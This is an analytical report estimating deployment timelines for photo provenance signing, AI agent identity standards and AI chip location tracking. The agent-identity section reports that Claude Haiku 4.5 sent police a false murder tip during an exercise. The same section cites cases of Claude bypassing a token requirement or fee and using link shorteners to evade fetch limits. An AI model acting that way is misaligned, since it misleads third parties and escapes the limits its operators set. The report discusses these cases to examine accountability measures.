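Supporters argue it is easier to prove a photograph real than fake. A detector has to be updated for every new generator, whereas a signature made at capture stays valid however good the fakes become. Real pictures need this protection because people can dismiss them as AI-generated. Gregory's colleagues at the human-rights group WITNESS began to build signing tools about fifteen years ago, after people claimed real footage from Syria was false. They raised the idea with Apple in about 2016, but Gregory says they were too early.

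A newsroom can benefit from signing its files even if no others do, because its audience can check them. IPTC reports that one Japanese broadcaster has used C2PA in production for a year and that Ukraine's public broadcaster signs its journalism.

The most basic objection is that a misleading picture can carry a genuine signature. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen showing a fake. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) checks whether the subject was three-dimensional, which helps detect photographed screens but not staged scenes. The research organisation RAND also criticised the claims made for provenance in a June 2025 commentary, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*. Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance* cites RAND as warning against overpromising on the security benefits of these systems.

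How much the objections matter depends on what people want provenance to do:

- **Prove that a real photograph is real.** Each signed picture helps by itself, so protection is proportional to coverage.
- **Make people suspicious of unsigned pictures.** This requires nearly all honest pictures to have a record. At 0.54% coverage, the lack of one means nothing.
- **Catch every fake.** One generator that leaves no mark is enough to defeat this, and forgers can choose which generator to use.

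RAND's warning applies most clearly to the last of these. Partial coverage could even do harm if people assume that a picture without an AI label is real. Maurice Jakesch, a social scientist quoted in the Indicator audit, warned that incomplete labelling may have unexpected effects on trust.

Provenance records also raise privacy objections because they can include the photographer's name and location, which could endanger someone who films police violence. C2PA lets people remove some details, but World Privacy Forum notes that others may still be able to recover them. C2PA acknowledges in its own assessment of possible harms that governments might misuse the system. If people come to distrust unsigned pictures, photographers who need anonymity may have to risk their safety to be believed.

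Designers have reduced this conflict. Version 2.0 of the specification, released in January 2024, moved personal identity out of the core standard, and Microsoft has published a prototype that hides who signed a file. Apple puts the same signature on every developed picture, so the signature does not reveal which phone took it. A phone can sign pictures by default without naming the photographer, as long as it records only that a real camera took the picture and lets the owner turn the feature off.

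### What late coverage is worth

Convincing fakes arrived before content provenance was widely deployed. In March 2023, many people mistook an AI image of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat for a photograph. If we date the threat's arrival to that image, the public has been exposed for more than three and a half years.

Late coverage cannot fully close the gap, because nobody can add a capture signature to an unsigned photograph from 2024. A newspaper can sign its archive now, but this proves only that each picture existed in that form when the newspaper signed it. Someone who starts signing new photographs in 2030 can still prove the origin of every picture they take from then on.

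News organisations also have a partial substitute for C2PA. They can call the photographer, compare a picture with known views of the place, and look for other pictures of the same event. This takes time and is least practical for the millions of pictures that strangers post every day, which are also the pictures C2PA covers least. Participants in a June 2026 workshop described in Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact* found the standard difficult to implement even in newsrooms, because it affects every step of their work.

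### How many more years

With California's platform rule starting in January 2027, most output from the large AI generators could be labelled on the large networks within one or two years. Only a few companies have to agree on formats, and LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube already labelled everything from OpenAI in the March test.

Signed photographs will take longer. Suppose the goal is for more than half of new photographs on large social networks to reach viewers with a readable record. The phone has to sign the picture, the record (or a link to it) has to survive, and the network has to show it. If each of these happens 80% of the time, independently of the others, the total only just passes half:

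0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

The speed of rollout probably depends mainly on phones. In a fast case, phone makers follow California's rule worldwide, and all new phones sign pictures by default from January 2028. If people replace a quarter of all phones each year, 80% of phones will sign pictures after 3.2 years, in early 2031. Networks and publishers would also have to be ready by then.

In a slow case, most makers delay default signing outside California until 2032, and people keep their phones for six years. Reaching 80% would then take 4.8 years, which means late 2036. Software updates for existing phones could bring either date forward, while disagreement between Apple and C2PA could push it back.

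This suggests deployment will take about four to ten more years from December 2026. The slower half of that range seems more likely, because Apple's system is still opt-in and many news publishers have kept no photo credits since at least 2019. The deployment lead time would be ten to sixteen years from C2PA's founding, and the exposure that began in 2023 would last eight to fourteen years.

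## Identity for AI agents: agents in use before the standards

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model filled in the form on a police website as though it might know something about the case. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026)). They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

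An *agent identity* is a verifiable statement of which AI agent is acting, who runs it and what it is authorised to do. If the tip had included one and the website had checked it, the site could have refused the form, or the police could have contacted Anthropic the same day instead of waiting for Anthropic to find and report the incident.

An identity would not have stopped the model from trying to send the tip, and it is not evidence that a tip is true. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude bypassed a token requirement or a fee to reach data, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Attaching an identity to those requests would have helped people trace them afterwards, but preventing them would have required better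 training or tighter restrictions.

### Four questions about a visitor

People use "agent identity" for the answers to several questions, and a system that answers one may be no help with the others.

| Question | Answer in the police case | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this visitor an agent? | Yes | A signature on the request, or signs of automation in its behaviour |
| Which agent is it? | Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test | A separate signing key for each agent |
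| Who answers for it? | Anthropic | A link between the key and a company |
| What may it do? | Example tasks, but not sensitive forms | A permission that the website can check |

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, made an early case for such identities. According to the paper, they are most useful where an AI system can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people. It recommended limited experiments and advised against shutting agents without an ID out of services. A payment company could instead limit how many requests those agents make, which would give their operators a reason to adopt IDs.

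A follow-up, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), discusses where services should require IDs and when an ID should link to the user behind the agent. It suggests that services could enforce IDs by giving agents a channel separate from human traffic. A service could then require an ID from everything that arrives through that channel, without having to guess which visitors are human.

### One signed request

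The most widely used method so far is Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025. It works much like a website's certificate in reverse, since the visitor proves its identity to the site. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. Suppose a company's shopping agent visits a shoe shop:

1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed place on its own website.
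2. The agent prepares its request and signs the shop's domain name, the location of the company's key file, and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
3. It sends the request with the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the location of the key file.
4. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It stores the key for later visits.
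5. The shop decides whether to serve the agent, slow it down or refuse it.

The shop needs no earlier contact with the company. Older methods are weaker because any program can copy the text a browser or bot uses to identify itself, and agents' IP addresses often belong to cloud providers, which share them among customers.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key from that file signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. A malicious agent's operator can register a domain and sign valid requests, then move to a new domain when sites block the old one.

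The basic signature also covers the website but not the page or the contents of a form. With the police tip, it would have shown that a particular company's agent contacted the site, but not that the agent wrote the tip. To show that, the agent would also have to sign a fingerprint of the form's contents. The draft leaves this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages.

Anyone who intercepts a basic signature can reuse it on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). A stolen key is more serious, because the draft has no way to revoke one. The company can delete the key from the file, but each website keeps accepting the key until it next fetches the file, which can take a day in the draft's example.

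### One delegated authorisation

A signature cannot tell a service whether a particular person has allowed the agent to act. The usual tool for that is OAuth, a standard that already lets people connect one app to another without sharing a password. Suppose a woman wants an agent to read her calendar but not change it:

1. The agent sends her to the calendar service with a request for permission to read.
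2. She signs in to the service directly, sees what the agent wants, and approves it. The agent never sees her password.
3. The service gives the agent a token, a temporary credential that allows reading and nothing else.
4. The agent presents the token with each request. If it tries to delete an appointment, the service refuses.
5. She can cancel the permission later, and the service then stops issuing or accepting tokens for it.

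Unlike a signature, this limits what an agent can do even when it makes a mistake. But the service may record only that the woman's account was in use, without distinguishing her actions from the agent's. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues proposed three linked credentials to fix this. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third records that the user gave the agent certain powers. A service could then check all three and keep a record of who did what.

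The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, reviewed the field in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). It found that existing tools work reasonably well when one organisation controls the agent and the services it uses. They work less well when an agent crosses between organisations, keeps running after the user has left, or hands part of the job to another agent. The second agent should get no more power than it needs, and the service should be able to trace the permission back to the user.

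### Standards behind practice

Cloudflare accepted signatures from bots seven weeks after proposing the method. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has moved more slowly. The dates below come from Rijo and the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | Cloudflare publishes its proposal |
| 1 July 2025 | Cloudflare adds signatures to its programme for verified bots |
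| October 2025 | Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard build payment schemes for agents on the same method |
| 23 October 2025 | The IETF approves a working group |
| April 2026 | The group's deadline for submitting its main specifications |
| 4 May 2026 | Google publishes guidance on checking its experimental signatures |
| 1 September 2026 | The group adopts its first draft |

The group therefore adopted a draft four months after it was due to submit a finished one. Companies gained experience by starting early, as Google and Cloudflare did with post-quantum cryptography, but they also have to deal with changes to the draft. It has changed the format agents use to give the location of their keys, and some agents still use the old format. Each website can choose whether to accept the old format.

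Even a finished standard would leave much undone, because the group's charter excludes authenticating the user behind an agent, rating agents' behaviour, and detecting bots that do not take part. It also excludes traffic that goes straight to a service's programming interface, bypassing the pages people see.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI models to tools and data, covers some of that traffic. Its 2025 specifications base authorisation on OAuth and require a token to name the server it is for, so that a malicious server cannot use it elsewhere. But they make authorisation optional, and they do not cover agents opening ordinary web pages. NIST began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. This work is at an early stage, and NIST's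 guidance would not bind private companies.

Another proposal would add delegation to signed requests. Pauly (2026) asked an IETF group in February whether to adopt a format that lets an agent sign under a pseudonym or a company's name, or with a credential showing that someone has authorized it to act for them. A single format for all three would make it easier for a website to require more proof for a payment than for a search.

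### How much agent traffic carries a signature

No one seems to have published the share of agent requests that are signed. Meunier and Major write that most web requests carry no signature, but those include requests from people. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, as does the browser Amazon offers to agent developers. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses by default. Agents therefore sign some of their requests but far from all, and only a few network companies could give a much more precise figure.

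Figures for automated traffic as a whole don't show how much of it comes from agents acting for users. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic to its customers' sites is automated, and that agents are the fastest-growing part. The trade site PPC Land gives Cloudflare's figure for early June as 57.4% of requests for web pages. It puts crawlers that collect training data at 50.6% of "the total" and search crawlers at 10.7%. Those two add up to 61.3%, more than the 57.4% for all bots, so they must be shares of bot traffic or of some part of it. Agents acting for users are in the remaining 39%, along with other kinds of bot.

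Cloudflare could settle the question, because it recognises agents and checks their signatures. Useful data would cover requests from agents acting for users, excluding crawlers, and show what share carry a signature and what share carry one that the website used in deciding what to do. Many names signed with DNSSEC go unchecked, which suggests that the two shares could differ widely.

A signature may also identify only the service an agent comes from. Amazon signs with one key for its whole service, so a website can tell that a visitor came from Amazon's service but not which developer built the agent. Amazon plans separate keys for customers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the same problem with identifying users, since a server sees only the intermediary that sends the request. For most visits, websites still cannot tell on whose behalf an agent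 is acting.

### Privacy and control

An agent identity that can be traced to its user could expose what that person reads, buys or asks about on every site the agent visits. Meunier and Major therefore advise against tying a key to an individual, and suggest keys that identify a company or a role instead. That protects users, but it leaves the company to deal with complaints about its users. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

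Privacy and accountability conflict less than they seem to, because a website rarely needs the user's name. A shop needs to know that someone will pay, and the police needed to know whom to call about the tip. The company that runs an agent can keep a private record of which user gave each instruction and disclose it only when the law requires. This works if the company is trustworthy and keeps good records, but not when someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, because the user and the operator are then the same person.

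Another worry is that a few network companies will decide which agents can use the web. Any website can check signatures itself, but most will probably leave this to the company that handles their traffic. In *Your site, your rules* (2026), Cloudflare offers all its customers separate controls for search bots, training bots and agents. Its *BotBase for Operators* (2026) describes how operators submit their bots to the company's directory and declare how they use content. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signatures but calls Cloudflare's approval programme centralised. Applicants must meet Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and they drop off the list if they become inactive.

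If a few companies decide which agents websites trust, a new or small operator may need approval to attract users and users to get approval. That concentration would also speed up deployment, as it did when browser makers and Cloudflare switched on post-quantum key establishment. Web certificates offer a partial solution, since several browser makers keep separate lists of the authorities they trust. One company's mistakes would do less harm to agents if websites could choose among several directories and operators could appeal a rejection. The IETF group has to consider the effects on the openness of the web, but its charter leaves reputation to others, so a finished standard will not decide who runs the lists of trusted agents.

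Cloudflare accepts that identity is not enough. In *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), the company announced that it would keep checking whether verified bots obey websites' instructions, including requests to slow down. These checks give only operators who sign a reason to protect their reputations.

### When a site can refuse unsigned agents

Signing has some immediate benefit for an honest agent, because a website's operator can let it through instead of mistaking it for an attacker. This protection is proportional to coverage. Stopping dishonest agents is harder, since they can leave out the signature and imitate an ordinary browser. Meunier and Major say that the operator learns nothing about a visitor from a missing signature, because people don't sign their requests either.

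A website therefore needs two things before it can refuse unsigned agents. Nearly all the agents it wants must sign, and it must be able to tell the others from people. The first condition depends on what the site stands to lose. Let *s* be the signed share of visits from wanted agents, weighted by their value, *V* the value of all those visits, and *H* the harm that unsigned agents do. Refusing them costs (1 − *s*) × *V* and saves at most *H*, so it is worthwhile when:

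*s* > 1 − *H*/*V*

Suppose wanted agents bring a shop $100 of profit a day and unsigned agents cost it $5. The shop should wait until 95% of wanted visits are signed before blocking unsigned agents. If unsigned agents cost a bank $50 for every $100 that wanted agents bring in, the bank can start blocking at 50%. The figures are invented, but the same reasoning explains why payment companies moved early. It also suggests that ordinary sites need signing to be about as common as HTTPS was when Chrome began asking users for permission before opening insecure sites.

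The second condition can be harder to meet. If a site gets 10,000 visits a day from people and its detector wrongly flags 1% of them, the site turns away 100 of those visits a day, even if every honest agent signs. Better detectors may not solve this, because agents increasingly use the same browsers as people.

Sites can avoid the problem by asking every visitor for credentials before a sensitive action. A bank already makes customers sign in before they move money, so it can require an agent to present a delegated permission there and ignore who is reading its public pages. An API built for agents can refuse unsigned requests from the day it launches. But a police tip line would lose some frightened witnesses if it required everyone to identify themselves, so it has to accept anonymous tips. It could reject signed agents and filter the remaining submissions for spam, as the Philadelphia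 site apparently did, but it could not reliably keep out an agent that hid what it was.

### How many more years

Suppose the goal is for 95% of requests from agents acting for users to carry a signature that names a responsible company, and for large websites to check it. If adoption follows a logistic curve with growth rate *k*, it takes 5.14/*k* years to rise from 10% to 95%.

In a fast case, 10% of these requests are already signed, and the share grows as quickly as post-quantum key establishment did (*k* = 2.3), reaching 95% in 2.2 years, in early 2029. Growth usually slows near the end, so early 2030 is more realistic. Adoption could be this fast because a few companies run the most popular agents and a few others handle much of the web's traffic. They can add signatures and checks without users having to do anything, and neither group has to wait for the other because unsigned requests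 still work.

In the slow case, the IETF finishes in mid-2028, and the share doesn't reach 10% until then because operators waited for a stable format. If it then grows at the slower rate for HTTPS, with *k* at 0.6, it takes another 8.6 years to reach 95%, in early 2037. Cheap open-weight models could slow adoption this much by spreading agents among many small operators who gain little from signing. A law could speed it up, as the American rules for signing phone calls did for large carriers, but it would be much harder to apply to foreign and amateur operators.

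That gives about 3 to 10 more years from December 2026. The first half of that range is more likely as long as large companies run most agents. The deployment lead time would be roughly 5 to 12 years, counted from Cloudflare's proposal. If the threat arrived with the police tip in July 2026, exposure would last 3.5 to 10.5 years.

Delegated permission will probably take longer on the open web. The formats for passing permission between organisations are unfinished, and each service has to decide which powers users can grant separately. Banks, card networks and large software companies could have it within the same three to ten years because they already control sign-in and bear the losses from fraud. A small website that lets anyone fill in a form cannot check permissions and has little reason to ask for them.

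## Compute tracking: the pace of chip design and replacement

An AI agent can start signing its requests after a software update, but some kinds of tracking need a new chip. *Compute tracking* means knowing where advanced AI chips are, who uses them and for how much computation. A government might want this to catch smugglers, to see who could train the most powerful models, or to check that other countries are keeping an agreement to limit training. The United States has mainly tried to catch smugglers, because it restricts sales of advanced chips to China. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, acknowledged to senators that computers containing its chips are being smuggled into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

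### Four kinds of tracking

The table orders the kinds by how soon each could begin. The time for the first kind comes from a US rule, and the time for the third comes from the deadlines in a US bill. The other two times are rough estimates.

| Kind | What it can show | What has to change | Time until it can begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by data centres and cloud companies | Who rents the chips | Rules and paperwork | Months |
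| Chip registry | Who bought each chip and where it should be | A shared database, and a duty to report resales | About a year |
| Location check by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Software, and a network of trusted servers | 1 to 4 years |
| Chips that report on or limit their own use | What a chip has been used for | The design of the chip | 3 to 5 years |

Reporting can begin quickly because it needs no new technology. Chinese companies could not import certain chips but had been renting them in foreign data centres. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued a rule to stop this. A data centre now needs a licence if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The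 rule took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS filed it. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) puts the limit at 12 million points of processing performance and says that data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027. If these are the points that older export rules use, the limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But reporting leaves BIS relying on what companies tell it about their customers.

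A registry would list each chip's serial number, buyer and intended location. Without one, a regulator who learns that a chip is in Malaysia cannot tell whether it belongs there. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends that a single body know where each chip should be, even after several resales.

Some chips can already *attest*, meaning that they give signed evidence about their own state. Nvidia's current chips measure their built-in software and sign the result with a key stored on the chip, according to the company's description of its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. The service compares the result with the expected values. This shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its built-in software, but not what its owner has been computing.

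Some proposals go further than tracking chips and would limit their use. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes chips that stop working if nobody can verify their location. It also cites a RAND proposal to slow the links between chips, which would make the chips much less useful for training large models. The think tank CNAS has discussed operating licences, which a chip would need to keep running.

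### One location check

GPS is a poor way to locate an AI chip. Its signals often cannot get through data centre walls, and IAPS reports that someone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. The main alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a "landmark", a trusted server in a known place.

Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in the same city sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its own key and sends it back, which proves which chip answered and that it did not prepare the answer in advance. The reply arrives after 8 milliseconds. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal had to go there and back, so the chip can be no further away than:

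8 ÷ 2 × 200 = 800 km

Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, is about 1,900 km away, and a round trip to it through fibre takes at least 19 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. This holds even if part of the route used radio, which travels at 300 km per millisecond, because the chip could then be at most 1,200 km away.

The chip may be much closer than 800 km. If it is 50 km away, the signal needs only half a millisecond, and winding cables and busy equipment account for the other 7.5, so the check overstates the distance by 750 km. Such delays can only make a chip look further away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little about where the chip is. If the reply took 25 milliseconds, for example, the regulator could not tell a chip in Hainan from one in Kuala Lumpur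 with a bad connection.

Using several landmarks locates a chip more precisely than using one, because the chip must lie within the distance limit set by each. IAPS estimates that such methods are accurate to about 10 to 1,000 km. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the speed of light in fibre, 32 km corresponds to a third of a millisecond, so even a small delay in the equipment makes the result inaccurate.

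A regulator could estimate distance more tightly by assuming that signals travel at typical internet speeds, but this assumption makes cheating easier. At a typical 100 km per millisecond, an 8-millisecond round trip suggests a distance of up to 400 km. A smuggler with a private fibre line, free of other traffic, could reply just as quickly from almost 800 km away. IAPS warns of this attack. Secure checks therefore have to accept a less precise estimate.

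A location check also fails if someone extracts a chip's key, since another machine near the landmark can then respond in its place. Even a perfect check cannot show who is using the chip, which matters because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it.

IAPS concluded in 2024 that a software-only system was feasible in the near future and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Engineers have since demonstrated the method on H100 chips, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. In 2026, CSET also judged the method feasible but called its cost "non-trivial" and its shortcomings significant. It recommended combining signal checks with physical inspections. IAPS and CSET agree that the checks would be most useful for giving inspectors leads.

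### The law and Nvidia's software in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the United States was close to requiring some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department impose the requirement. Supporters want to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by October. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Act will therefore probably become law, though lawmakers had not published the final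 text by 5 December.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give Commerce one year to require a first "chip security mechanism", up from 180 days in the original bill. Commerce would have two years to assess better mechanisms and could then take up to two more to require them. If the act passes in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by the end of 2027, and better ones might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

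The first deadline may not produce any location checks, because on-site inspections also count as a mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so a smuggler could borrow or move chips before an inspector arrives. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so on a plain reading it does not cover chips that are already in a foreign data centre and stay there, or chips that never leave the United States.

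Nvidia has moved faster than Congress. Its location software, Fleet Intelligence, began as an option for customers and can indicate which country a chip is in, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that buy AI chips and rent them out) outside the United States, but it gave no start date.

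Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time. Nvidia did not publish the total number in use, but its cloud service alone runs hundreds of thousands, so the share must be small. That share could rise quickly because Nvidia, like a browser maker, is a gatekeeper. Demand for its chips exceeds supply, and it can refuse to sell to a company that won't install the software. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval for chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

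Fleet Intelligence runs on the owner's computers, and a smuggler has no reason to install it, so it mostly shows that honest customers still have their chips. It can help find smuggled chips only if someone keeps a registry and follows up when a registered chip stops responding.

### From a new design to most chips in use

The lead time for tracking has to include both the years before a chip with the new function goes on sale and the years that older chips stay in use. The table adds these up for two of the four kinds. The times for deciding on a location check come from the deadlines in the Chip Security Act. The design and manufacturing times are assumptions based on Nvidia releasing a new generation about every two years (Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Vera Rubin in 2026).

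| Part of the lead time | Location check in software | Chip that limits its own use |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to require | 1 to 4 years, including design and trials | 1 to 2 years |
| Design and security testing | Included above | 1.5 to 2.5 years |
| Manufacture | None | About 6 months |
| Replacing or updating chips until 90% have it | Under 2 to 5.4 years | 3.1 to 5.4 years |
| Total | About 3 to 9.5 years | About 6 to 10.5 years |

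Security testing matters more here than for most software, because the chip's owner may be the attacker and can work on it in a laboratory for as long as necessary. No update can repair a flaw in the fixed part of the chip, and the same limitation delays post-quantum signatures. A function that isn't ready for one generation of chips may have to wait about two years for the next.

Replacement times depend on how long chips stay in use and how fast sales grow. Large cloud companies typically depreciate their servers over five or six years. Suppose chips last six years, and every new one supports a location check from a certain date. If sales are steady, a third of the chips in use will support the check after two years, because two of the six years' worth of chips will have been sold since that date.

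Suppose Nvidia also issues a firmware update, a change to the software built into a chip. It works on chips sold in the previous three years, and 80% of their owners install it. After two years, the new chips make up 33% of the total and the updated ones another 40% (80% of the half that can be updated), which gives 73%. The right-hand columns repeat both calculations for a market in which the computing power sold doubles every year.

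| Years after new chips gain the check | Steady sales: new chips only | Steady sales: with update | Doubling sales: new chips only | Doubling sales: with update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 73% | 76% | 94% |
| 4 | 67% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The update makes the most difference in the early years, especially if sales are steady. By year six all the old chips are gone, so the update no longer matters. Rapid sales growth helps because new chips soon outnumber old ones, an advantage that IPv6 and the repair of old software never had. AI chip sales have grown very fast in recent years, but they may not keep doubling.

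The three-year assumption is reasonable if new chips gain the check at the end of 2027, because chips sold in the preceding three years will mostly be Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on those two generations but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. The H100 demonstration suggests that location checks could run on some Hopper chips too. Updating those chips would raise the two-year figures.

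The assumption that 80% of owners install the update is less certain, and the other 20% would include the smugglers. Coverage therefore helps in a different way from encryption. As with unsigned photographs, a missing answer is informative only when nearly all the other chips answer. In a registry of a million chips abroad, if 73% answer the checks, 270,000 do not, and a smuggled chip is easy to hide among them. If 99% answer, only 10,000 do not. Since data centres often hold thousands of chips each, inspectors might be able to visit most of the places where these should be.

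### Objections from industry and China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, later said that Nvidia staff had privately responded to them with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the account. But the company now plans to make its own tool compulsory, which suggests that basic location checks are feasible.

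The association has a stronger case when it calls the checks "untested". Nobody has run them on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to deceive the regulator. CSET therefore advises BIS to let companies try different methods first and to choose among them after a testing period. Testing would use up some of the time before a mandate, but it could prevent a serious mistake like relying on SIKE, the post-quantum method that researchers broke with one processor core.

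Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking will not work at scale, because chips sit inside servers within several layers of other companies' infrastructure, and a chip's location means little without that context. But a check that only has to rule out China does not need to run in real time. The point about context is stronger. A forbidden customer may still be using a chip in a permitted country, so location checks need to be combined with reporting by cloud companies.

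Tracking also burdens honest buyers. Rudometkin, who supported the aim, told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now had to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance".

Nvidia's best-known objection is about security. After China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, Nvidia wrote in 2025, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The regulator had cited American proposals for tracking exported chips. A location check can work without being able to switch a chip off or read its data, and Nvidia has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on customers' computers. But a foreign buyer still has to trust the chip's built-in software, which an American company writes and can update.

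*The Chip Security Act*, a page from the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says that the act forbids kill switches. But the wording it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch, which leaves companies free to add one. It also means that the act will not give the United States chips that limit their own use. Such chips would need another law or a voluntary decision by Nvidia.

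China's distrust may limit tracking more than any technical problem does. Chinese companies can buy chips designed in China, which American checks do not cover. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, so that chip designers need not police their own customers. This addresses a conflict of interest within the United States, but China would hardly regard a body certified by BIS as neutral. If the two countries ever agreed to limit training, they would need checks that both could inspect, and designing those would add to the lead time.

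### Whether tracking could be outdated on completion

Tracking takes years to deploy, and in that time developers learn to do more with the same chips. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the best in the world, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

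Rules that apply only to computing clusters above a certain size can miss large training runs, because a smaller cluster can do the same work by running longer. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster performs 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. A cluster a tenth that size would not have had to be reported, yet it could do the same work in under four months at full speed, or in nine to ten months at a more realistic 40% of full speed. A developer could therefore have trained most of the 2026 Claude models without owning a cluster that the order covered.

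The limit in the new remote access rule is far lower, but it could become outdated in the same way. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Suppose that this continues, and that a company rents 760 H100 chips, just below the rule's limit as worked out earlier. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company gets 40% of that in practice. To train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today, it would need:

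now: 10²⁶ operations, about 10 years

in two years: 10²⁶ ÷ 36 = 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about three and a half months

in four years: 10²⁶ ÷ 1,296 = 7.7 × 10²² operations, about three days

Nobody knows whether efficiency will keep growing sixfold a year, and a small cluster may lack the memory or fast connections that some methods need. But even at half that rate, a fixed limit would soon allow much more than it was meant to.

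The same progress makes old chips more important. In the doubling market, chips without a location check fall to 5% of all computing power after four years if there is no update. But about three-quarters of the computing power in use at the start is still running, and developers can do far more with it than they could four years earlier.

Computing power still matters. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it to run experiments and large numbers of agents as well as to train their final models, so a limit on training operations leaves much of this use unrestricted. According to unnamed sources in a November 2026 report by *The Business Times*, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. If that is right, better algorithms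 have not made up for a shortage of chips.

Whether tracking will become outdated depends on its purpose. Tracking can keep working as a way to hold a rival behind, because the country with more chips also benefits from better algorithms. If the aim is to stop anyone from training a model with a particular dangerous ability, tracking can only delay this, because the number of chips needed keeps falling and will eventually be too small for anyone to police.

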